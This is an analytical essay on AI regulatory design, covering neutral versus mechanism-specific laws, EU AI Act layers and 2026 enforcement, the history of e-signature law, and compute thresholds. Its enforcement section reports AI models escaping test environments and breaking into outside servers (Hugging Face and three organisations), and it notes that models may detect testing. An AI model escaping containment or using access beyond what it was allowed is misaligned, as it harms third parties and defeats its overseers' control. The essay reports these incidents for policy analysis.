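A rule that names a specific mechanism provides certainty, but it may stop fitting the technology. In *The Argument against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), the legal scholar Paul Ohm argued that this is an advantage because it forces legislatures to reconsider the law. When people move to a new technology, the old rule no longer covers what they do, and legislators have to decide again what the law should allow. A neutral law extends to the new technology even if nobody who voted for it had that technology in mind.

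A technology-neutral law can grow broader as technology changes, even if legislators never revisit it. Suppose Congress lets police obtain "any record of a person's communications" when such records consist of telephone bills. Thirty years later, the same words might cover everything a person has told a chatbot, which would give police a much greater power than anyone had debated. If Congress had written "telephone bills", police would have had to ask it for the new power. Similarly, a duty written for chatbots could later apply, without debate, to AI agents that run a company's accounts.

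Ohm's argument assumes that legislators respond when a law no longer fits current technology, and US surveillance law gives reason to doubt this. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 gave stored emails stronger protection for their first 180 days than afterwards, at a time when few people kept messages for long. In 2026, Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* was still urging Congress to act. Cooper's *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (2026) attributes gaps and inconsistencies in the Act to forty years of technological change and concludes, contrary to Ohm, that modern privacy law needs technology-neutral rules.

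A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, puts more pressure on legislators than obsolescence does. Lauenroth (2025) argues in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* that the repeated renewals of Section 702, a US foreign surveillance power, show how such clauses make Congress deliberate. Lauenroth also considers the objection that this argument underestimates Congress's dysfunction. A legislature can attach an expiry date to a neutral law as easily as to a specific one, so Ohm's concern is a good reason to schedule reviews but a weaker reason to prescribe a mechanism.

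### Making it cost more to skip a safeguard

The argument from deterrence is more direct. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can save $10 million by skipping a safeguard, that the fine is $100 million, and that a regulator has a 30% chance of inspecting the company. The expected fine is $30 million multiplied by the chance that an inspector can prove a breach.

Under an open duty, such as one to take "adequate precautions", the regulator has to show what precautions would have been adequate and why the company's choices fell short. The company will bring experts who disagree. If the regulator succeeds 20% of the time, the expected fine is 0.3 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $6 million, which is less than the $10 million the company saves by skipping the safeguard.

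If the law names the safeguard, the regulator only has to show that it is missing. Suppose the regulator succeeds 90% of the time. The expected fine then rises to $27 million, and skipping the safeguard is no longer profitable, even though the fine itself and the number of inspections have not changed.

With these figures, the law deters the company whenever the regulator can prove a breach more than a third of the time. A legislature could also make the open duty effective by raising the fine above about $167 million, or by inspecting more than half of all companies. But more inspections cost money, and if nobody is sure what "adequate" means, a careful company may lose its case and pay the higher fine for a safeguard that worked.

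This argument depends entirely on the gap between 20% and 90%, and both figures are made up. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may offer evidence of the gap's real size, because it includes open-ended duties about how companies design their systems. The gap will also vary between mechanisms. An inspector can easily establish whether a log file exists, but may find it much harder to prove that a company's cybersecurity falls short of a technical specification.

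### Complying with the device and not the aim

The deterrence argument also assumes that a company will install either a working safeguard or nothing. A company may also be able to install a cheaper, token version that meets the legal description but does little. Suppose this version costs $2 million, and the regulator can prove it inadequate only 20% of the time under either kind of law.

| What the developer does | Expected cost under an open duty | Expected cost under a named mechanism |
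|---|---|---|
| Installs a working safeguard | $10 million | $10 million |
| Installs a token version | $8 million | $8 million |
| Installs nothing | $6 million | $27 million |

The company's cheapest choice is to do nothing under the open duty, and to install a token version of the required mechanism under the mandate. The mandate changes the company's behaviour but may not make the public any safer. Volkswagen's cars were an extreme case, since they had real pollution controls that the software turned down in normal driving.

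Supporters of mandates can reply that the law should require the device both to exist and to work. If a law requires a filter that blocks requests for weapons advice, inspectors can send it such requests and count how many get through. Suppose these checks raise the chance of exposing a token safeguard from 20% to 50%. The token version then has an expected cost of $17 million, and the working safeguard becomes the cheapest choice. The measurement problem returns in a smaller form, because the company might tune its filter to the inspectors' requests. But testing whether one filter blocks a known kind of request is easier than testing whether a whole model is safe.

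### Box-ticking and false assurance

Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can lead to a "box-ticking attitude". A safety team that has to satisfy a list of requirements may stop looking for dangers that are not on the list. Customers and politicians may also take compliance as proof that a product is safe. This could be worse than if the law had required nothing, because customers might use a dangerous model more freely or politicians might put off writing a better law.

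Performance standards can produce the same false assurance. Volkswagen's diesel cars had passed an official emissions test, and buyers had no reason to doubt the result. Management-based rules can also produce it, when a company writes an impressive plan that its engineers never read. Coglianese concedes that gaming, fraud and tunnel vision can arise under any type of regulation, although performance standards may make some of these more likely by focusing attention on a narrow goal. Box-ticking is therefore a reason to inspect carefully under any rule, and doesn't by itself favour outcomes over mechanisms.

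A drawback specific to mandates is that, after an accident, a company that installed the required device can argue that it did everything the law demanded, even if its staff knew of a danger the device did not address. The legislature can weaken this defence by stating that installing the device does not excuse a company from its other duties, but the company then loses some of the certainty that made the mandate attractive.

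### When there is no proven mechanism

The hardest objection to answer is that, for many AI risks, there may be no suitable mechanism to prescribe. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of frontier models are poorly understood and that many safety practices are still at an early stage. One specific rule they give as an example would require developers to fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. An inspector could check whether a developer had used this method, but that would not show whether the model would help someone build a weapon. Developers would also have to keep using the method even if a better one came along.

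A mechanism can be worth requiring even if it does not make a model safe. A log can help investigators find the cause of an accident, and a control built into a chip might help a government find out who has the computing power to train a dangerous model. Legislators can require either without first solving AI safety, but they have to be clear about what the mechanism is for, since a company with perfect logs could still release a model that helps people build weapons.

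The lack of a proven safeguard is also a problem for outcome rules. If nobody knows how to keep a model's risk below the legal limit, letting developers choose their own method does not help them meet it. The regulator would have to keep the model off the market or ignore the breach.

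## The case for neutral statutes with specific rules beneath them

A legal system can regulate at several levels of detail. A legislature can impose a broad duty, a regulator can issue rules that spell it out, and a standards body can describe technical steps that satisfy the rules. The statute is usually the hardest to change, so supporters of a layered approach want to keep it general and put whatever is likely to go out of date into texts that officials can rewrite more quickly.

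### Principles first, rules later

In 2024 Schuett and colleagues worked out a version of this approach for frontier AI. They place every requirement on a spectrum from a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed" to a 70 mph limit. They rate individual requirements rather than whole laws because a law can sensibly be exact about one matter and vague about another.

Regulation would start with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks of frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators would closely supervise how each developer interpreted these principles, with powers to demand information and correct bad practice. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough. Some inspectors might work permanently in developers' offices. Meanwhile, the government would hire people who can assess safety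 cases. As good practice became established and regulators learned more, they would turn principles into specific rules.

Rules can also become less specific over time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began moving toward broader requirements in the 1990s because its detailed ones were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. But AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry, whereas early nuclear regulators knew more because the US military had developed the technology.

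To decide how specific a requirement should be at most, Schuett and colleagues ask four questions:

- Do experts understand the risk, including the chain of events that leads to harm?
- Is it clear which behaviour would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- Do companies' own interests already match the aim of the rule?

Choosing who should write the detailed rules means asking which body has the expertise, how quickly it can update the rules, whether its incentives match the public's, and whether the body above it can supervise its work.

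By these criteria, reporting duties could already be quite specific in 2024, because governments knew roughly what information they wanted from developers and companies had reasons to withhold it. Rules for model evaluations were not ready to be that specific. Evaluation results depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do, and a developer's own staff usually know best how to do this with their model. Schuett and colleagues would therefore keep evaluation requirements general even in voluntary standards, where a premature rule would be easier to repeal.

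The answers to these questions sometimes conflict. If a company is under commercial pressure to neglect a poorly understood risk, the pressure may be a reason for a specific rule, while the poor understanding is a reason for a principle. Schuett and colleagues are unsure whether bad incentives favor rules or principles, since a company that would abuse a principle may also game a rule. They recommend close supervision, assuming that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can prescribe them.

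Experts can often find flaws in work they could not do better themselves, as an engineer can with a bridge design. But most of the evidence in a safety case would come from the developer's own tests, on a model that may detect when it is being tested. A regulator who cannot check those results can judge only whether the argument is well made. I think this is the weakest point in the proposal, and hiring more staff will only partly fix it.

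### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU AI Act is the main working example. Article 55 sets out its strictest duties for general-purpose models, which apply to those with "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure. The article does not name a particular test or security product, or set a maximum level of risk.

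The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies more detail. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter commits to write a framework for managing systemic risks, analyse those risks, decide whether they are acceptable before proceeding, and report to the AI Office. These commitments are mostly management-based regulation. The chapter also lists specific security measures, such as encrypting stored model weights, but a developer may replace them with others that achieve the same objectives.

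Harmonised standards are the most technical layer. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The Code has a weaker effect, but developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists. A developer that uses neither has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

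The Commission can also amend parts of the Act quickly through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can use them to adjust the compute threshold, the criteria for classifying a model as a systemic risk, and the lists of documents that developers must keep. It cannot use them to rewrite the safety duties in Article 55, whose practical content changes through the Code and the standards instead.

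### Reporting an incident

The duty to report serious incidents shows how the layers fit together.

| Layer | Who writes it | What it requires | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Parliament and the member states | A report "without undue delay" | New legislation |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, in a process run by the AI Office | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A revised Code |
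| Company procedure | The developer | Named staff who detect, assess and report incidents | A decision by management |

Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as to someone's health. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

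Suppose a developer's agent breaks into another company's server on a Monday, and one of the developer's engineers notices odd network traffic on Thursday. The Code's five-day deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so someone has to decide whether the engineer's suspicion counts as awareness. A developer with no monitoring may not become aware for months. The deadline is far more precise than "without undue delay", but how well it works still depends on the developer's internal procedures.

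In July 2026, OpenAI, which had signed the Code, disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

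Benifei's complaint does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the exemption covers a laboratory test that ends up on somebody else's server. A more detailed Code would not resolve this, because a code cannot extend the scope of the statute.

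### What the Commission has enforced

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. But the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

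The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in an interview that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

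On September 11, after more questions about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could go further in extreme cases and "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By mid-October the AI Office was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office considered them insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

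On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened a formal investigation (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that investigations could begin in December or January. People familiar with the matter told it that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. Euronews had already asked whether the Act covers models that escape during testing (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

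Four months of letters show one advantage of a broad duty, which is that officials could ask how developers contain their agents without waiting for an amendment to the Act. If the AI Office had been enforcing a fixed list of safeguards from 2024, it might have had no legal basis for some of these questions. But it has yet to show that it can turn an unsatisfactory answer into a finding that a company broke the law, and four months of letters are not enough to tell whether the system will make models safer.

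The EU AI Office also has few staff for the job. The unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, although Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office. A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can help with difficult scientific questions, but the office still needs staff to read the documents and test the models.

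### Tools for keeping rules current

A safe harbour is a named way of complying that the law accepts as sufficient without making it compulsory. Suppose a statute requires developers to protect model weights from theft, and the regulator announces that following a particular security specification is enough. A small firm can follow the specification, while a larger one can use something better. When a new method proves effective, the regulator can add it to the list without banning the old one. But the regulator has to remove methods that stop working, or the law will protect companies that use safeguards attackers know how to defeat.

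A "state of the art" clause updates a duty without anyone rewriting it. Article 55 requires developers to use evaluation protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". If researchers find a much better way to detect dangerous capabilities in 2027, a developer that still relies on its 2025 tests may fall short, even though the Act hasn't changed. This works well when outside experts can identify the best methods. But in frontier AI, the leading developers carry out many of the best evaluations themselves and may not publish them. They would also have a reason to delay adopting an expensive method if adopting it would make it a legal duty for everyone.

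Sunset clauses are less risky in a layered system because the statute's broad duty still applies when a detailed rule expires. If the whole statute expired, the public might lose its protection. A regulator could require a specific test for two years and then have to justify keeping it. But developers may be reluctant to build expensive systems around a rule that could soon disappear.

The AI Act contains a weak version of a sunset clause. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts lasts five years, but it renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states object. Automatic renewal puts much less pressure on legislators than a true sunset clause would. The Commission must also review the Act periodically, though a review can end without any change to the law.

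### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Critics of layered regulation argue that it hides political choices in technical documents. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risk, but some risk will remain, and the article does not set how much the public should accept. Under the Code, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office. The company that profits from releasing a model therefore makes the first decision about risks that could affect millions of people.

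Harmonised standards raise a similar problem. CEN and CENELEC, the main European bodies writing standards under the Act, are private organisations where industry experts do much of the work. For high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, the standards must turn broad requirements about data quality and human oversight into technical specifications. Voters cannot remove the people who write them, and many civil society groups cannot afford to send someone to years of committee meetings. Delegated acts are more accountable because Parliament can block them, though it cannot amend them.

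Some delegation is unavoidable, because no parliament can debate every encryption setting. The objection to delegation is much stronger when experts decide how much harm is acceptable than when they decide how to measure it. A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk itself and leave the methods to experts, provided that someone can check whether the level is met. It can also keep more control over the experts. Schuett and colleagues would leave more of the detail to the regulator where industry dominates a standards body, and they note that the regulator can keep the power to decide whether following a standard counts as compliance. They are also wary of irreversible delegation.

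### Late standards and voluntary codes

The layered approach depends on the lower layers being ready when companies need them. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. According to Lawfare, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them to as late as December 2027, depending on whether harmonised standards and the bodies that assess compliance were ready. Gao reports that the final amendment moved the rules for standalone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. Standards were meant to help the law keep up with the technology, but waiting for them helped delay the rules for standalone systems by 16 months.

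The duties for general-purpose models, by contrast, took effect on time, although the Code arrived about two months late and only three weeks before they applied. The two cases differ in several ways, and high-risk systems are far more varied than frontier models. Still, the comparison suggests that a layered law needs a stopgap, such as a code or interim guidance, so that a slow standards committee cannot delay the whole statute.

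Voluntary guidance can also become compulsory in practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that following the Code costs a developer $5 million a year. The developer's own method would be just as safe and cost $3 million, but convincing the Commission that it is as safe would take another $4 million of legal and technical work. The developer will follow the Code, because that work would cost more than the $2 million saved on safeguards. Other developers will make the same calculation, and the Code's method may become the only one in use.

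There are early signs of this. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, thinks the first requests show that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply "with its three chapters another way". On that reading, a company that rejects the Code still has to measure itself against it. This brings back some of the lock-in that a neutral statute was meant to avoid. The AI Office could reduce it by publishing each alternative it accepts, so that the next developer to use that method would have much less to prove.

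### Licensed private bodies

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes giving the detailed work to competing private organisations that government licenses and oversees. A developer could choose to join one, which would certify that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse its models. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights, would still apply.

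Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough, and does not want to decide in advance which approach to governance is best. Private bodies could compete on cost and technical standards, and one might rely on frequent testing while another uses continuous monitoring. Because developers now update their models almost weekly, the certificate would cover the whole company and not only particular models, so it could include research practices and models used only inside the company.

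A company that rejects the EU's Code of Practice still has to comply with Article 55, whereas a company that does not join a private body under Ball's proposal has no extra safety duties and remains exposed to lawsuits. Developers will join only if they expect those lawsuits to cost more than certification. Few will do so if courts rarely hold developers responsible for their customers' crimes. If courts often do, the protection becomes valuable, but some victims lose a claim they would otherwise have had.

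The incentive is also weakest for the largest disasters, because a developer cannot lose more than it owns and so gains nothing from protection against damages above that amount. Ball mainly wants to prevent the gravest harms, and for these a legal duty enforced before any accident seems a more reliable incentive than relief from damages afterward.

Competition among private bodies could speed up learning, because a developer dissatisfied with outdated tests could move to a body with better ones. But developers could also switch to get easier tests. Ball anticipates this "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, though the government would have to recognise when a body had become too lenient. That would require staff who understand frontier models well enough to judge the body's work, and the EU is still trying to hire such people.

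## Do technical mandates go out of date? Electronic signatures and compute thresholds

Supporters of layered regulation keep technical detail out of statutes because they expect it to become outdated in them. Electronic-signature law is a good test of this because legislators with the same problem made different choices within a few years. In 1995 Utah wrote one technology into its statute. By 2000 Congress and many other states had chosen technology-neutral wording, and the European Union had tried to combine the two approaches.

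### How a digital signature works

A digital signature uses two matching keys, which are long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. When Alice signs a contract, her software runs the text through a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. The software encrypts that string with her private key and attaches the result to the contract. To check the signature, Bob's software decrypts it with Alice's public key, hashes the contract again and compares the two strings. If they match, the signer held the private key and nobody has changed the text since.

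Bob still can't be sure that the key belongs to Alice, because a forger could publish a key under her name. A certification authority deals with this problem by checking Alice's identity and issuing a certificate, a file that links her name to her public key and carries the authority's digital signature. Someone also has to publish a list of cancelled certificates, because thieves will steal some people's keys. This arrangement is called a public key infrastructure.

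### What Utah enacted

Utah's Digital Signature Act set up a licensing system for certification authorities. *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996) described the system while other states were deciding whether to copy it. To get a licence, an authority generally had to post a bond or letter of credit, employ staff who knew the rules and use reasonably secure systems. It then faced an annual audit. A signature verified by a licensed authority's certificate satisfied any legal requirement to sign. Courts had to presume that it belonged to the person named in the certificate and that this person had meant to sign.

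The Act was less of a mandate than its reputation suggests. Nobody had to use a digital signature, certification authorities could operate without a licence, and other marks could still count as signatures under general law. In effect, Utah created a safe harbour for one technology and gave extra legal weight to signatures made with it. But the state could also seek an injunction against an unlicensed authority whose methods created an unreasonable risk of loss. Biddle wondered whether a zealous official might use this power against PGP, a popular encryption program whose users vouch for one another's keys without a central authority.

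Some of the details lasted only a year. The 1995 version reserved licences for lawyers, financial institutions, title and escrow companies, and certain public bodies. It also let a state agency approve the cryptographic systems that licensed authorities used to sign certificates. In 1996 the legislature rewrote much of the Act, opening licences to other businesses and letting the agency review software and publish reports instead of approving systems.

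By then other states had begun to copy Utah. A committee of the American Bar Association had planned to publish a model law but delayed it indefinitely, and one member told Biddle that a majority thought legislation like Utah's was "simply unnecessary". Without a model law, many states used Utah's Act instead. By April 1996 at least nine states had passed or actively considered digital-signature bills. Five of them had bills based directly on Utah's, including one that followed the 1995 version, which Utah had already replaced. Three years later, according to Scoville's *Clear Signatures, Obscure Signs* (1999), thirteen states had general digital-signature statutes, at least six of which also regulated certification authorities.

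### Who paid for a stolen key

Biddle mainly criticized the Act's liability rules. The Act required key holders to take reasonable care of their private keys and set no limit on what a careless holder might owe. It protected certification authorities much better. They owed nothing for a forged signature if they had complied with the Act's material requirements. If they had issued a certificate improperly, they owed at most the "recommended reliance limit" written in it, and no punitive damages or lost profits.

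Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief guesses Alice's weak password, copies her private key and signs for a $200,000 loan. Her certificate has a reliance limit of $10,000. The authority that issued it pays nothing if it followed the rules, and at most $10,000 if it broke the rules on issuing certificates. Alice could owe $200,000 if a court finds her negligent. If she had carelessly disclosed a credit card number instead, she would generally have lost no more than $50, according to FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation*.

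Alice would also struggle to prove that the signature wasn't hers. If she were disputing a signature on a paper document, she could overcome the presumption that it was valid simply by denying that she had signed. Under Utah's Act, according to FindLaw, she needed "clear and convincing evidence", and a thief who has copied a key may leave none.

The drafters had a reason to protect certification authorities, since supporters of such laws believed that uncertainty about liability was keeping the industry from getting started. Opponents replied that commercial authorities were already appearing without legislation, and that lawyers might lock in business models the market would otherwise reject. A neutral statute can also put too much liability on consumers. But because Utah built its law around certification authorities, it had to decide how to divide losses in an industry that barely existed.

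### Why Utah repealed the Act

Utah repealed the Act in 2006. The National Notary Association gives two reasons: Utah's commitment to a single technology conflicted with the technology-neutral laws that followed in 2000, and public key infrastructure had failed to "gain traction in the state". The Association gives no usage figures, so the second reason rests on its judgment as a professional body.

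The low uptake is hard to blame on obsolete technology, since web browsers still use public-key cryptography to check that they have reached the real website. They rely on certificates in X.509, the format that Utah's Act named in 1995. But getting a certificate to sign a lease was a lot of trouble. Biddle imagined Alice taking her public key to an authority on a floppy disk, along with proof of identity. Utah's legislators chose a technology that lasted, but for a use that few people wanted. Their experience is a better fit for the argument that lawmakers cannot forecast markets than for the argument that the mechanisms they choose soon become obsolete.

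The law itself did become redundant, and the legislature took six years to remove it. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20* repealed 29 sections and amended 12 others, in laws on subjects ranging from limited liability companies to controlled substances. When a statute names a technology, references to it can spread through the rest of the code.

Along with the rules on digital signatures, the cleanup removed a useful provision that was worded by function. Utah had let people appear before a notary by videoconference or other electronic means, provided that the method was as reliable as meeting in person. Many states later passed laws allowing remote notarization, especially during the COVID-19 pandemic.

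### The neutral American laws

The national body that drafts uniform state laws finished the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in 1999, and every state except New York has since adopted it. Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) in 2000. Their central rule is that nobody may deny a signature legal effect solely because it is electronic. An electronic signature can be any sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign.

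E-SIGN also turned technology neutrality from a drafting principle into a limit on state law. A state may replace the federal rule by adopting the official text of UETA. It may also write its own procedures, but these must not require a specific technology or give one greater legal effect. Congress had in mind preferences like Utah's presumptions in favour of public-key signatures. States keep more freedom when buying goods and services for themselves.

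The neutral wording predates the smartphone but covers a finger drawn across a touchscreen or a click on "I agree" without amendment. One reason it has lasted is that it requires so little. A typed name at the end of an email can qualify, and neither Act requires a signature to be hard to forge. If Alice denies that she clicked, the other party has to prove that she did, perhaps with login records or a code sent to her phone. UETA lets people prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works, so the legislature could leave businesses and courts to decide how much security was enough.

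Scoville had warned against giving every electronic signature the same legal protection, because in 1999 most were either much weaker than ink or much stronger. Scoville proposed that legal protection should match the reliability of the weakest signature that qualifies for it. UETA and E-SIGN satisfy this rule because they give electronic signatures little special protection. Utah gave strong protection to signatures based on excellent mathematics, but a thief could still sign as someone else by guessing the password on that person's computer.

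### Europe's two tiers

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) took a middle course in its 2001 Model Law on Electronic Signatures. Under the model law, a signature suffices if it is as reliable as its purpose requires. The law lists functional signs of reliability, such as whether the signer alone controlled the signing data and whether anyone can detect a later change to the document. A country may also announce in advance which methods qualify, so people do not have to go to court to find out.

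The EU had already divided electronic signatures into tiers. Under Directive 1999/93/EC, courts could not reject a signature merely because it was electronic, but only one kind was equivalent to a handwritten signature. It had to be an "advanced" signature, which the directive defined by function, with a qualified certificate, and be created by a secure device. The directive named no algorithm, but in practice suppliers met these requirements with public-key cryptography.

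| Law | What can count as a signature | Special treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, 1995 | A digital signature verified through a licensed authority; general law covers other marks | Strong presumptions for public-key signatures |
| UETA, 1999, and E-SIGN, 2000 | Any sound, symbol or process adopted with intent to sign | None; E-SIGN limits state preferences |
| UNCITRAL, 2001 | A method reliable enough for its purpose | A country may approve methods in advance |
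| EU, since 1999 | Any electronic signature may have legal effect | The qualified kind equals handwriting |

The upper tier attracted few users at first. In 2006, the year Utah repealed its Act, the European Commission reported that people used qualified signatures much less than expected. Banks and other firms had built login systems for their own customers and had little reason to let anyone use them elsewhere. Europe's functional wording and Utah's specific wording led to similar outcomes, which suggests that the main problem on both continents was a lack of demand.

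The eIDAS regulation replaced the directive in 2016. It required member states to recognise one another's qualified signatures and made it easier for a provider to hold a person's signing key remotely, which can remove the need for a smart card. A 2024 amendment requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. People will be able to use it to prove their identity and to make qualified signatures, which will be free for private purposes. The two tiers have lasted 27 years, but the EU has had to rewrite the law around them twice, and governments are now supplying the tool because the market did not supply it.

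### When an algorithm breaks

Utah's Act used the term "asymmetric cryptosystem", which covers a broad family of methods. If the legislature had named an algorithm and a key length, the law would have gone out of date much sooner. In 1995, a 1,024-bit key for RSA, then the leading public-key algorithm, would have seemed cautious. But researchers factored a 768-bit RSA key in December 2009, and US federal standards required agencies to stop using 1,024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA that its AI agents had found with guidance from human experts (Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, 2026).

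Newer methods can fail sooner. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that could resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack, found by its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher, that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, which was easy because nobody had deployed it. If a statute had required HAWK by name, firms would have had to keep using it until the legislature changed the law.

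The more detail a technical rule contains, the faster it goes out of date. Utah wrote public-key cryptography into law more than thirty years ago and it is still useful, but the recommended key length lasted less than twenty years. A legislature can require signatures to meet the current federal standard and leave the algorithms to the standards body, which can remove a broken one much faster than the legislature could.

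### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is also a technical detail in a statute. It determines which developers have extra duties, not what they must install, so an outdated threshold puts those duties on the wrong companies but doesn't force anyone to use obsolete equipment.

The case for compute thresholds is largely practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can verify it, whereas nobody can test capabilities until the model exists. But the compute needed for a given capability falls as training methods improve. If a capability takes *C* operations now and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, it will take *C*/*g*^*t* operations after *t* years.

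Suppose that efficiency triples every year. After three years, a developer can reach a capability that once took 10^25 operations with 10^25/27, or about 3.7 × 10^23. EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, so three years have now passed. Tripling is close to what the research group Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024, but the rate is uncertain and may have changed since. The result depends heavily on it:

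| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 5 times | 8 × 10^22 |

At the fastest of these rates, a model could match the capability that originally triggered the strictest duties and still be trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, the much lower figure that the Commission uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

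Meanwhile, the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. If that continued for three years, the largest training run would use 64 times as much compute as the largest run at the start. A threshold set at the starting level would then be less than 2% of the compute used in the largest run, and many models that nobody considers leading would exceed it.

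These two trends call for opposite corrections. The EU would have to multiply its threshold by about 64 to cover only the leading models, but divide it by 27 to keep covering every model as capable as those of 2023. The choice depends on the law's purpose. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours a higher threshold. California's SB 53 addresses harms of a fixed size, such as more than 50 deaths. A model that can help cause such harms does not become safer when other models overtake it, which favours a lower threshold.

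### Criticism of the threshold

Meyers and colleagues consider the compute threshold a departure from neutrality that diverts effort from assessing risk to counting operations. They are particularly concerned about distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one. The small model may inherit dangerous abilities while staying well below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat the small model as part of the large one if the same developer made both, but not if another company did the distillation. The developers of two nearly identical small models could therefore have different legal duties.

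The Center for Data Innovation notes that training compute is also a poor guide to reasoning models, because much of their computation happens when they answer a question. It sees no strong technical basis for the American threshold of 10^26 either. The Biden administration first used that figure in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

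Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a neutral alternative, since it is easier to measure, harder to game and closely related to how many people a model might harm. A study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre also proposed it as a key indicator, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider a model's reach when deciding whether to place the model in the strictest class.

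User numbers are a reasonable measure for risks that grow with use, such as manipulation or a widespread fault. They would work badly for biological weapons, where one user may be enough to cause the harm, or for a model that escapes from the developer's test environment before it has any customers. Nobody can easily count the users of a model whose weights anyone can download. A developer also learns how many users a model has only after release, which is too late to trigger a duty to test it before release.

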